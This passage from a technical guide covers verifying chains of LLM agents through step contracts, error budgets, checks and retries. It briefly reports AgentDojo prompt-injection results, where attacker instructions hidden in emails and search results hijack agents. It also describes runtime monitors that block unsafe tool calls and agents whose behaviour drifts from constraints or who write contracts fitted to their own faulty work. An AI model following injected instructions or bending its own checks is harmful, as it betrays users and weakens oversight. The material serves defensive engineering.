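ContrAgent also did well on three other benchmarks, though some of the results have limitations. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in emails and search results. In replayed runs by GPT-4o, ContrAgent lowered the attackers' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks. But the contracts took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a builder wouldn't have. A version with contracts learned from recorded attacks lowered the rate to 0.79%,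 but it was tested on those same attacks. On R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded runs, ContrAgent's F1 score for identifying unsafe runs, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 91.8%, slightly above the human score of about 89%.

On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field. No task had four attempts that were all both successful and free of violations. This was almost entirely due to a rule against sending text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, 19% to 59% of tasks met both conditions in all four attempts. A total count of violations is therefore of little use to a builder if it gives this rule the same weight as a limit on refunds.

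Checking is fast because each automaton needs only its current state, however long the run has been. In the three benchmarks with tool calls, with up to 65 contracts active, the median check took between 0.1 and 0.6 milliseconds per call, and 99% of checks took less than 1.4 milliseconds. Speed is therefore no reason to leave such contracts out. Their main limit is that a tool call contains only part of the relevant information. For example, a contract can't distinguish a payment of 1.25 euros from any other small payment.

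### Proving that the steps fit together

*Lean4Agent* uses Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, to verify the links between steps in a workflow. A language model writes preconditions and postconditions for every step, and Lean checks that each precondition follows from what earlier steps establish (the link condition from the previous section).

Writing contracts for the steps can reveal mistakes that are easy to miss when reading one step at a time. In one software repair workflow, every step ran without the earlier conversation, but a late step had to verify the repair using evidence that only an earlier step had seen. In another workflow, an agent judged the options of a multiple-choice question one after the other in the same context, so its view of the first option could influence how it judged the rest.

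The Lean proof assumes that a model starting from the precondition can reach the postcondition. This assumption is very weak, because "can" covers a model that succeeds half the time as well as one that succeeds 99% of the time. Six steps in a row would all succeed in 1.6% of runs with the first model and 94% with the second. The proof establishes that the plan makes sense if every step works, but not how often the steps work or whether the written conditions express what the user wanted.

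Lean4Agent can check after a run whether the premise held. Lean evaluates the precise conditions, such as whether an output matches a schema. Python programs check conditions that Lean can't decide, such as whether a link works, and a language model judges those stated only in ordinary language.

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, the researchers chose three that passed verification and three that failed, and five other models then carried them out. On 50 hard software problems, those that passed solved 58.3% on average and those that failed solved 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%.

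Every model did better with the verified workflows, but each group had only three workflows, and the verified ones for software also tended to have better retry loops. Some of the difference may therefore come from better planning overall, with verification as a sign of it. Repairing a failed workflow and rerunning only that one would be a cleaner test.

The project did repair workflows, though for a different purpose. When a verified workflow failed on a problem, a model used the diagnosis to revise it and tried again. This solved another 7.5% of the software problems on average, but a second attempt alone would have solved some of them. The comparison on 20 failed questions about papers is fairer because revision with the formal diagnosis and revision without it both got another attempt. Revision with the diagnosis solved about 22%, compared with 15% without it.

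### Checking the workflow graph

Some errors can be found without contracts for individual steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph from a workflow's code, with steps as nodes and possible transitions as edges. It then runs six checks for problems such as steps that lead nowhere, loops without an exit and undeclared tools. In one example, the developer of an email-sorting agent added a step that drafts replies to normal emails but forgot to connect it to the step that sends them, so these replies would never go out. A test using only urgent emails wouldn't find this.

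One check looks for a human approval step. A stricter version removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. For the six payment steps, it would find that the agent can reach the bank without human approval. It would find nothing wrong with the 1.25, because the graph contains no amounts.

Xavier and colleagues tried the checks on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. Five had structural defects, and ten had no human approval step. These numbers don't show how common such defects are, because the researchers included typical mistakes on purpose. They also concede that some of the ten didn't need human approval. In one popular framework, the tool recognises an approval step only if its name contains "human", so it would miss a step called "manager sign-off".

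Agentproof can also combine the graph with rules about order, much like ContrAgent's, and follow every possible path. In one workflow, this revealed a missing review on a path that none of ten random runs had taken. But it also reports paths an agent would never take. The checks take about a tenth of a second even for 5,000 nodes, so running them before every release adds almost no delay.

None of the three systems can take contracts for arbitrary agents and derive what the agents guarantee together. Dantas and colleagues found no general framework of this kind for multi-agent systems. Their list of open problems also includes assume-guarantee contracts between segments that an agent plans during the run. An algebra for combining contracts exists, but nobody has shown how to apply it when the parts are language models with unpredictable outputs.

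*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) solves the narrower problem of keeping agents from all waiting for one another. A designer, or a model during the run, describes which agent sends which message to whom, and software derives a program for each agent from that description. Agents running these programs can't deadlock as long as every model call returns, but the method doesn't check what the messages contain.

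### When the contract itself is wrong

The most serious objection to relying on contracts is that a contract may be wrong, in which case a passed check means little. For example, one of Agentproof's own rules is meant to ensure that somebody approves each software deployment, but it requires the approval to come after the deployment. As Xavier and colleagues define this type of rule, a run breaks it only if a second deployment starts before the approval, so an agent that deploys once without any approval passes.

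Contracts written by language models can be too weak, impossible to satisfy, or incomplete. *Path2Spec* (2026) re-examined specifications from an earlier tool and found that many of the "verified" ones had no postcondition, or only the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes a specification for returning the longest text in a list that no answer can meet if the list contains "a" twice. Omissions seem to be more common than contradictions. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) classified errors in specifications for a program verifier and found that 58% were missing parts and 4% were incorrect parts.

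Lean4Agent reports a manual check of all 1,460 conditions in its 12 test workflows, which found 36 errors, or 2.5%. Correcting them changed none of the verdicts, but all 36 conditions were too weak, so the errors didn't cancel out. In a chain that relies on one condition to protect money, a 2.5% chance that the condition is too weak would matter.

The danger is greater when a model writes the contract after seeing the work. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement together with a faulty program. The models wrote a specification that was both well-formed and true to the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Specifications that accepted the faulty program were less common, but the model had more often adapted these to the fault than merely made them too weak. Similarly, an agent that has already read the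 invoices might write a contract that treats full stops as decimal points, and its table would then pass.

The best protection is to settle the contract with the user before the work starts. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) describes a project that used language models to write 44 Python modules. The most important fix was to freeze the contracts before generating any code and to send open questions to a person. Adding missing rules to a contract improved the results on unseen tests more than switching to a stronger model. Dantas and colleagues report that one tool translated 44.4% of requirements correctly into temporal logic on its own, and 86.1% when it could ask the user about ambiguities.

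If a model has to draft the contract, the builder can keep that model away from the work. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes the contract first, and the contract is then checked and repaired without looking at any code. If the contract conflicts with the user's original task, the task takes precedence. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) adds an independent reviewer, who checks the contract against its sources before it is frozen. Neither arrangement helps if the user forgot to mention a relevant fact, for example that some suppliers write numbers in the German format.

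Another reply is that people can review a short contract more carefully than a long run. This is convincing for the payment run, which handles 400 invoices, while the two contracts above have 18 conditions. It is less convincing for Lean4Agent, whose workflows had about 120 conditions each. ContrAgent makes the review easier by translating each formula back into ordinary language. Its τ²-bench contracts also needed only 37 rules for three fields, though partly because they left out every rule that depended on facts in the database.

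Reviewers should test a contract as well as read it. *VerusEval* (2026) also tests whether a specification is empty, and whether it accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026) recommends a set of test inputs that includes incomplete, contradictory and out-of-scope cases. The result should change when an important fact changes, but not when the fields are reordered. For step one, the builder can write a few small tables by hand. The contract should accept a correct table, even with its columns reordered, and reject an empty table and one with 1.25 in place of 1,250.00. This takes minutes and doesn't require running the agent.

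Careful review is more worthwhile when contracts are reused. ContrAgent's contracts refer to tools rather than to a particular model, so a company can keep them when it changes models. But any wrong rules are kept too, and by then a dozen chains may be using them. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore gives every contract a version number and a single owner, and only the owner may change it. When someone notices that the approval for deployments comes too late, the owner can correct the rule once and find every chain that still uses the old version.

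## Setting an error budget for the chain and its checks

A classical contract requires a step to keep its guarantee every time its assumption holds. An agent that misreads one invoice in 10,000 and an agent that misreads one in ten both violate this contract. To distinguish between them, the builder has to state how often each step keeps its guarantee, then work out how those rates affect the whole chain.

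Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, added probabilities to contracts by treating some of a component's inputs as random and giving the component a level, the minimum probability that it satisfies its contract. A company could tell a supplier how the inputs will vary and ask for a component that satisfies the contract in at least 90% of runs.

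This level can be misleading in a chain, because a run in which the assumption is false still counts as satisfying the contract. Suppose step five of the payment run receives a correct table in 60% of runs and writes a correct file in 90% of those, or 54% of all runs. The 40% of runs with an incorrect table also count as satisfying the contract, so the step's level is 94%. The more useful number is 90%, the probability that the step keeps its guarantee when its assumption holds.

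Delahaye and Caillaud also prove that the levels of two components multiply, but only if their random inputs are separate and independent. Neither component may produce the other's random input, but in a chain, each step produces the next step's random input. A builder who uses conditional probabilities doesn't need this restriction.

### Adding up the risks

Let *q*ₖ be the probability that step *k* goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. By the chain rule of probability, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability

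(1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ) ≥ 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ)

The inequality holds because a failed run has exactly one first mistake. The probability that the first mistake happens at step *k* is *q*ₖ times the probability of reaching that step without a mistake, so it is at most *q*ₖ. Adding the *q*ₖ over all steps therefore gives an upper limit on the chance of failure.

Like the product, the sum is valid even if the steps aren't independent. In the made-up results for 200 payment runs, the six risks add up to 10.3% before rounding, so the success rate must be at least 89.7%, and the actual rate was 90%.

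Each risk is conditional on the earlier steps being right, so that an inherited error isn't counted again at every later step. If the builder instead counted every output that was wrong for the original job, and no step repaired an earlier error, the six error rates would be 5%, 6%, 6.5%, 9.5%, 10% and 10%. They add up to 47%, so the formula would give a lower bound of only 53% on the chance of success, which is true but not very useful.

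The builder also has to measure each risk on inputs that the chain produces. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that a rate measured on standalone inputs may not hold for the outputs of earlier steps. An agent that flags discrepancies well in tables typed by a clerk may do worse with tables from another agent, even when those tables are correct.

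If a chain of 50 steps must succeed 95% of the time, its error budget is 5%, so each step may fail about once in 1,000 times. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives an exact limit of 0.103% per step instead of 0.1%, so adding up the failure risks is almost as accurate.

### Dividing the budget

Equal shares are a reasonable start, but some steps are much harder than others. If five of the 50 steps are hard and each may fail 0.5% of the time, five times its equal share, those five use half the budget. The other 45 steps may then each fail only about once in 1,800 times, so they have to be almost twice as reliable as under equal shares.

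A hard step's share of the error budget should depend on how much the step costs to improve. Suppose halving the risk *q*ₖ of step *k* costs *c*ₖ, whatever the starting risk. Reducing *q*ₖ by a small fixed amount then costs an amount proportional to *c*ₖ / *q*ₖ. If this ratio is lower for one step than for another, the builder can save money by tightening the first and relaxing the second. The cheapest division makes the ratio the same for every step, so a step that costs three times as much to improve gets three times the share. A step that makes many mistakes but is cheap to improve doesn't need a large share.

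If the company wants 97% of its payment runs to be right, it could divide the budget like this:

| Step | Measured risk | Share of the budget | Possible way to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read invoices | 5.0% | 1.3% | Compare the table with a control total |
| 2. Normalise currencies and names | 1.1% | 0.4% | Look up names in the supplier register |
| 3. Match purchase orders | 0.5% | 0.3% | Check that the order belongs to the supplier |
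| 4. Flag discrepancies | 3.2% | 0.8% | Add up everything billed on each order |
| 5. Write the payment file | 0.6% | 0.1% | Replace the agent with a short program |
| 6. Submit the payments | 0% | 0.1% | Compare the bank's confirmation with the file |
| Total | 10.3% | 3.0% | |

Step six needs a share too, even though it never failed in the test.

The builder also has to decide whether the budget applies to each run or to each invoice. Each run has 400 invoices, so a share of 1.3% per run allows step one to misread about one invoice in 31,000. If the 1.3% applied to each invoice instead, the budget would allow about five misread invoices per run. The budget also counts any payment to the wrong supplier as one failure, whether it is for 1.25 euros or a million euros, so the company may want a separate, much smaller budget for large payments.

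### Adding a check

Suppose a step produces a wrong output 2% of the time, and a check after it rejects 90% of the wrong outputs (its catch rate) and 5% of the correct ones (its false rejection rate). Out of 10,000 outputs, 200 are wrong, and the check accepts 20 of them. It also accepts 9,310 of the 9,800 correct ones. Of the 9,330 accepted outputs, 20 are wrong, or 0.21%.

This share is the accepted-state error. If *e* is the step's error rate, *d* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate, it equals

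*e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The table shows the effect on a chain of 50 such steps, each with its own check, if the harness repeats a rejected step until an output passes. The error rate is 2% and the false rejection rate is 5%.

| Catch rate | Accepted-state error | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 2.00% | 36% |
| 50% | 1.06% | 59% |
| 80% | 0.43% | 81% |
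| 90% | 0.21% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.11% | 95% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 99% |

If the check catches 95% of errors, the chain succeeds 94.8% of the time, and reaching 95% success takes a catch rate of 95.2%. Halving the agent's error rate would help about as much as halving the share of errors that the check misses. With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 90%, the chain also succeeds 94.8% of the time.

The false rejection rate has little effect on accuracy. Raising it from 5% to 30% increases the accepted-state error only from 0.21% to 0.29%. A higher rate mainly adds work, because the agent has to redo correct outputs. Even at 5%, the check rejects 670 of the 10,000 outputs, and 490 of those, almost three quarters, are correct.

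The catch rate has to be measured on the errors this agent makes. A model that judges the table may also misread "1.250,00" as 1.25 and accept the wrong amount, however well it catches other errors.

### Retrying what the check rejects

In the example, the check rejects 6.7% of outputs. If the chain stopped at the first rejection, about 3% of 50-step runs would finish.

Liu and colleagues analyse a simple way to continue. The agent tries a step, and the harness keeps the first output that passes the check. After a rejection, the agent tries again from the last accepted state. If the check rejects *R* attempts in a row, the whole run stops. Let *ρ* be the highest probability that the check rejects an attempt, and *α* the highest accepted-state error, both for steps that start from a correct state. All *n* steps are then right with probability at least

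[(1 − *ρ*ᴿ)(1 − *α*)]ⁿ

The first factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and the second is the chance that the accepted output is right. The formula follows from the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't require different steps to be independent. It is the best possible bound under these assumptions, because some chains succeed exactly that often. A chain that can repair an accepted error may succeed more often.

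With the example's values, *ρ* = 6.7% and *α* = 0.21%, the bound for 50 steps is:

| Attempts allowed per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 90% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

A second attempt greatly reduces the risk of running out of attempts, but attempts after the fourth reduce it very little. Retries don't make accepted outputs more reliable. Let *w* be the probability that an attempt is wrong and still passes. The harness accepts a wrong output on attempt *r* with probability *ρ*ʳ⁻¹*w*, since the check must first reject *r* − 1 attempts. Summed over all *R* attempts, this is *w*(1 − *ρ*ᴿ) / (1 − *ρ*). The probability of accepting any output is 1 − *ρ*ᴿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the probability that an accepted output is wrong, *w* / (1 − *ρ*), which doesn't depend on *R*.

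To guarantee 95% success over 50 steps, the error rate among accepted states has to be below 0.103%. If it is higher, the builder needs a better agent or a better check, because more attempts won't lower it.

### What the retries cost

Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example with 100 steps and up to 12 attempts per step. The check rejects half of all attempts, and an accepted output has at most a 0.02% chance of being wrong. The chain succeeds at least 95.6% of the time. The harness has to allow for up to 1,200 attempts, but the average is below 200 because a step ends as soon as an output passes.

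The average could be much higher if an accepted error led to a state in which the check rejected almost everything. But such a state would usually use up all the attempts and end the run, so a run can't pass through many of them. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that the average number of attempts is at most *n* + 3*nR* / ln(*n* + 1), however often the check rejects outputs after an error. In the example, this limit is about 880 attempts.

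If the target and the minimum chance of passing are fixed, the number of attempts to allow per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, and the average total number of attempts grows in proportion to the length. A chain ten times as long as the 50-step example would need only about one more attempt per step. But its accepted-state error would have to be ten times lower, which is likely to be the harder requirement.

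Restarting the whole chain scales far worse. An agent that makes mistakes on 2% of steps completes a 200-step chain without a mistake in 1.8% of runs. It would need 57 full runs on average, or more than 11,000 steps, to produce one correct run, and somebody would still have to recognise it. With the check from the example and a retry after each rejection, the agent would need about 214 step attempts, but only 65% of those chains would be right because errors have more chances to get past the check over 200 steps.

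Stricter checks can also take more compute. The average compute per accepted output is the compute per attempt divided by the chance that an attempt passes, so halving the pass rate doubles the average number of attempts needed. Suppose the harness accepts an output only if it passes ten runs of the same check. If each run independently accepts a correct output 95% of the time, a correct output passes all ten only about 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues show that for long chains, a majority vote over repeated checks can reach the same precision with less compute, if each check is right more often than not and the checks err independently.

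### Inputs that no retry solves

The retry formula assumes that every attempt at a step has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. This is the assumption most likely to be wrong. An agent that reads "1.250,00" as 1.25 because it doesn't know the notation will probably make the same mistake when it retries.

Suppose the agent always fails on 2% of a step's inputs and never fails on the rest. Its average error rate is still 2%, so a test with one attempt per input would give the same result as before. Suppose also that the check is a model judge with the same 90% catch rate and 5% false rejection rate, and that its verdict can change from one attempt to the next.

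| Attempts allowed per step | Correct runs, same risk on every input | Correct runs, 2% of inputs always fail | Runs that accept an error, 2% of inputs always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 88% | 36% | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 36% | 41% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 36% | 64% |

On the hard inputs, retries only give a wrong output more chances to pass. With unlimited attempts, a wrong output eventually passes on every one of these inputs, and the chain is no better than one without a check. A small limit is safer because it stops most of the failed runs before they accept an error, as with three attempts here, and someone then knows that they failed. An ordinary program such as the control total has an advantage as a check because it returns the same result each time it runs on the same wrong table.

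Liu and colleagues measured how much the benefit of retrying can vary. They gave reasoning models arithmetic problems in base 7 and counted how many problems each model solved at least once in 32 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 8% of three-digit additions on the first attempt and 98% within 32, about as many as independent attempts would produce. DeepSeek-R1-14B solved 14% of six-digit multiplications on the first attempt and 84% within 32. It would have solved 99% if every problem had the same 14% chance on each attempt. The smaller model never solved a multiplication with seven or more digits. These models are small and old, but any agent could similarly fail some tasks by chance and others because it can't do them.

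Other assumptions can fail too. A harness may tell the agent why the check rejected its output, which is often sensible but changes the odds for the next attempt. It may also continue with the best rejected output when the attempts run out, and then the accepted-state error no longer describes what the next step receives. Rejected attempts must leave no trace, but step six leaves one if it pays a supplier before the check rejects the result. The check must also cover everything the harness passes on. If it covers only the amounts but the next step also reads the agent's notes, an error in the notes gets through.

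Liu and colleagues' experiments don't test the formulas. They let models carry an answer from one mathematics problem to another, but the two problems were unrelated, so a wrong first answer didn't have to affect the second.

### Agent contracts that allow recovery

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes probabilistic contracts for agents. It builds on earlier work for machines controlled by software, including *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017), and adds a time limit for recovery. Hard constraints, such as a spending limit, must always hold, while soft constraints, such as a professional tone, may fail for a while.

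An agent satisfies a contract with parameters (*p*, *δ*, *k*) if two conditions each hold with probability at least *p* over a session of a given length, provided that the session starts as the contract requires:

- No hard constraint ever fails.
- Whenever more than a share *δ* of the soft constraints fail, the agent gets back within that tolerance in at most *k* steps.

The second condition is risky in a chain. Suppose step two leaves some supplier names unnormalised, and the agent corrects them two steps later. With *k* = 2, the correction satisfies the contract, but by then step three has already used the wrong names to match purchase orders. The time allowed for recovery should therefore end before the next step uses the output.

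Bhardwaj says that recovery turns an exponential decline in compliance into a linear one. An agent that complies with probability 99% at each step complies at all of 100 steps only 37% of the time. If it also recovers from 95% of its violations, at most 100 × 1% × 5% = 5% of sessions have an unrecovered violation. The calculation is right, but the linear formula is only the sum of risks from the start of this section. Under the lemma's independence assumption, the exact probability of having no unrecovered violation after n steps is 0.9995ⁿ, which still declines exponentially, but much more slowly. After 2,000 steps, this probability is 37%, while the linear formula gives a lower bound of zero.

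The main theorem concerns drift, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of violated constraints with how far the agent's recent actions differ from a reference. Bhardwaj assumes that drift *D* grows at a constant rate *u*, enforcement reduces it at a rate *vD*, and random noise also affects it. The expected rate of change is *u* − *vD*, so drift settles around *u* / *v*. If drift grows by 0.02 per turn and enforcement removes a fifth of it each turn, it settles around 0.1.

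This follows from the assumed equation, which may not describe how agents behave. Bhardwaj tested four models in financial-advice sessions of 12 turns. Under the equation, drift that starts low should rise quickly and then level off. But GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth, and the other models showed a similar late increase. The equation explained between 49% and 75% of the variation. The results don't show that drift would have levelled off after turn 12. The study also has no drift scores for agents without a contract, so it can't show that enforcement kept drift down.

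A larger test compared seven models with and without contracts. Mean compliance with hard constraints was 97.3% with a contract and 96.1% without, and the improvement was statistically significant for two models. But agents with contracts violated soft constraints 5.2 to 6.8 times per session, while those without did so at most 0.3 times. Bhardwaj takes this to mean that contracts reveal violations that would otherwise be missed. According to the paper, however, the same evaluator scored both groups, in which case contracts should not have made violations easier to find. The result is therefore poor evidence that contracts improve an agent's behaviour.

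For a chain, Bhardwaj multiplies the success probabilities of the agents and handoffs. If five agents each satisfy their contract 95% of the time and four handoffs each work 98% of the time, the chain succeeds at least 71% of the time. This assumes that, given a valid input, each agent's success doesn't depend on how earlier agents worked. Without that assumption, adding the nine failure risks and subtracting the total from 100% still guarantees at least 67%, only four percentage points less. Bhardwaj tested composition only on synthetic records of a loan-processing chain, without running any models.

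### Three layers of assurance

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use conditional probabilities instead. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three residents. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the home's rules. The second checks whether current conditions allow the plan, for instance whether a room is closed for a medical procedure. The third monitors the robot's movements. Each later layer assumes that the previous layer's guarantee holds.

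They argue for three layers because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. Checking the plan can't establish that a corridor will be clear, and checking the corridor can't rule out the robot bumping into someone. This is a good reason to run each check when its evidence is available. In the payment run, for example, the harness should check that a supplier's account is still open just before it submits the file. But this is a position paper without experiments, and an agent that only handles documents has no movements to monitor, so a builder needn't treat three as a fixed number of layers.

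With illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92% for the three layers, adding up the failure rates gives an overall success rate of at least 77%. If the later layers do better on plans that have passed the earlier ones, at 94% and 96%, the chain rule gives 86%. Bensalem and colleagues also offer an intermediate formula that adds back the probability of each pair of layers failing together. It gives an upper bound on the success rate, although they call it a lower bound, because it adds back too much when all three layers fail together. In their example it gives 83.0%, while the full calculation with the same failure rates gives 82.6%. A builder who relied on the formula could overestimate the system's safety.

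Bhardwaj warns that multiplying the steps' success rates overestimates the chain's success rate when all the steps use the same model, while Bensalem and colleagues think it underestimates it. For steps in sequence, Bensalem and colleagues are right if the failures tend to coincide. Two steps that each fail in 5% of runs both succeed in 90.25% of runs if their failures are independent, but in 95% if they always fail in the same runs. Correlated errors are harmful between a step and its check, because a check that fails on the same inputs as the agent catches fewer of the agent's errors.

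Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to measure. Successive steps in a run aren't independent samples, and the builder has to measure the rates again whenever the model changes. Uncertainty also accumulates along the chain. If each of 50 risks could be 0.1 percentage points higher than its estimate, the total could be 5 points higher, which is the entire error budget for a chain that must succeed 95% of the time.

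## Choosing the checks between steps

The error budget limits how many errors a check may let through, but some checks can't catch certain kinds of error at all. A builder should therefore start with checks that use few resources and give exact answers, and use a model or a person only for the errors those checks can't catch.

### Which controls could have reached real failures

For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues had Claude list the controls that could have observed the error and reached the affected state, and name the most direct one.

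| Control | Could have reached the run | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Re-reading the environment before acting on a belief | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule that ends stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| Provenance for stored facts | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | None |
| Policy that blocks certain actions | 32% | 3 runs |
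| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

These figures are judgements about logs. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place, so the table doesn't show how many failures each control would have prevented.

The judge comes first largely because a model allowed to read everything could in principle notice almost any error. A test covers only what it was written to cover, and most of the 95 runs were attempts to answer questions, where there is often nothing to test. Almost none of the runs changed anything in a shared system, so they also provide little evidence about checks before a payment.

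The 67% figure for task contracts is easier to act on. In 20% of runs of one system, CaptainAgent, the error was there from the start, mostly because the managing agent had given the other agents a garbled or different task. An easy safeguard is to have the harness copy the user's original instructions to every step.

### Checks that a program can run

A schema or type check covers only the form of an output, but it adds almost no overhead, so every handoff should have one. In the payment run, it would catch an omitted invoice number or a bank account number with the wrong check digits, but it would accept a wrong amount, such as 1.25 euros, or a valid account that belongs to someone else. The schema should also allow the value "missing", so an agent that can't find an invoice number doesn't have to invent one.

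Invariants and control totals catch rows that disappear, repeat or change. The harness should check the invoice count after every step. It should check the control total after step one and can then carry that total forward. If the 400 invoices add up to 612,480.00, the flagged ones add up to 38,200.00 and the list of exceptions is empty, the payment file must add up to 574,280.00. These comparisons take almost no work once somebody has supplied an independent total, but they don't catch a correct amount paid to the wrong supplier.

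Tests and proofs work best for steps that are ordinary programs, such as the short program that could write the payment file at step five. The builder runs them before release, so they add no work to each run. A test covers only the cases somebody tried, whereas a proof can cover every input within stated limits.

Language models have made such proofs easier to set up. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models propose a contract for each function in a program. A bounded model checker then searched all executions up to a chosen length for a violation. In one example, a function reads four bytes from memory, and the model's first contract required only that the address wasn't empty. The checker found an address with fewer than four readable bytes after it. After the model strengthened the requirement, the function passed the check, and every caller then had to supply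 four readable bytes.

On an operating system written largely by AI, this check took about 85 seconds and an estimated $0.15 per function. It produced 43 reports, and manual review confirmed 21 of them as bugs. Linux maintainers have accepted 14 of the 42 fixes that Sun and colleagues proposed. The confirmed bugs in the operating system mostly concerned arithmetic and memory. None involved a function that reported success after a partial failure or did things in the wrong order, although a rival tool based on language models found six bugs of that kind. A proof also covers inputs only up to a set size, so one for payment files of up to ten lines doesn't cover a file of 400.

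Another exact check is to undo a transformation and compare the result with the original. At step five, a program can read the finished payment file back into rows and compare them with the table.

The same idea catches the amount misread as 1.25 at step one, where the contract requires the agent to copy the amount as printed, "1.250,00". A program can write 1.25 as "1.25" and "1,25", and neither matches the printed text. This comparison also catches the error on the invoice with 10.000,00 before tax, which the check that added the tax to the net amount missed.

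Checking a step by undoing it misses errors that cancel out in reverse. If a program converts 1,000 dollars to 500 euros at a wrong rate and uses the same rate to convert back, it gets 1,000 dollars again. A subtotal copied from the wrong line of the invoice also passes. Some steps discard the information needed to undo them, so step two has to keep the letterhead name alongside the registered name. If a model does the undoing, as in DELEGATE-52, it may add its own mistakes, and the check will then reject correct outputs more often.

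### Checks against the outside world

An output can pass all of these checks and still rest on a false belief, as when the agent described earlier wrote a website into the wrong folder. In the payment run, the harness should query the supplier register and the ledger just before step six to confirm that each account number is current and each invoice is still unpaid. This takes a few queries per payment, but it misses errors in the register itself, such as an account number that a fraudster has changed.

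A program should make the comparison where possible, because agents can miss errors that look plausible. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported 91% of the obvious errors that faulty tools returned, but only 59% of the wrong values that looked plausible.

The work may also change between the check and the action. For example, a team may test one version of a program and release the next. The harness can prevent this by computing the payment file's fingerprint during the check, then refusing to submit any file with a different fingerprint.

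Recording provenance applies the same principle to stored facts. Wang and colleagues suggest a rule that no claim enters memory without a source. This rule would have rejected most of the fabrications for which they named provenance as the most direct control. They also want memory to record when an agent observed a fact, which version of the source it used, how certain it was and which conclusions depend on the fact. The harness can then find the conclusions to recheck if the fact changes. Without such records, a summary can present an unchecked claim as verified.

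In the payment run, each amount should point to an invoice file, and each exchange rate should have a source and a date. The harness can reject an entry without a source as soon as an agent tries to store it. This needs little beyond some storage, but it doesn't show that the agent read the source correctly. The 1.25 would pass this check because it does come from the right invoice.

### Asking the agent to check itself

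When no program can check an output, the simplest option is to ask the agent to review its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this tended to make answers worse. On a sample of school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they stopped the review as soon as the answer was correct, which requires already knowing the answer. GPT-4 reached 97.5% when its review was stopped this way.

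More recent results are mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, maths and causal reasoning. A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that the second pass corrects, and *h* the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. The second pass changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*, so it helps only if *a* is below *r* / (*r* + *h*). The last column of this table shows that threshold.

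| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Change in points | Helps only below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 17% | 35% | 19% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, maths | 80% | 48% | 4.2% | +6.5 | 92% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, reading | 86% | 21% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89% | 35% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |

This is a problem for long chains, whose steps have to be far more accurate than that. If a step is right 98% of the time and the DeepSeek model's rates apply, a second pass repairs about 1% of all outputs and spoils about 4%, so accuracy falls to about 95%. The loss may be larger because the few remaining errors are probably harder to repair.

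Self-checking works better when a model can compare its answer with explicit rules. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on puzzles that involve choosing true or false values to satisfy a logical formula. A second pass removed 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On harder questions of reasoning and knowledge, models changed up to 13% of their answers from right to wrong. Self-checking worked best on the puzzles, but a builder would have little need for it there because a short program can check the answers exactly.

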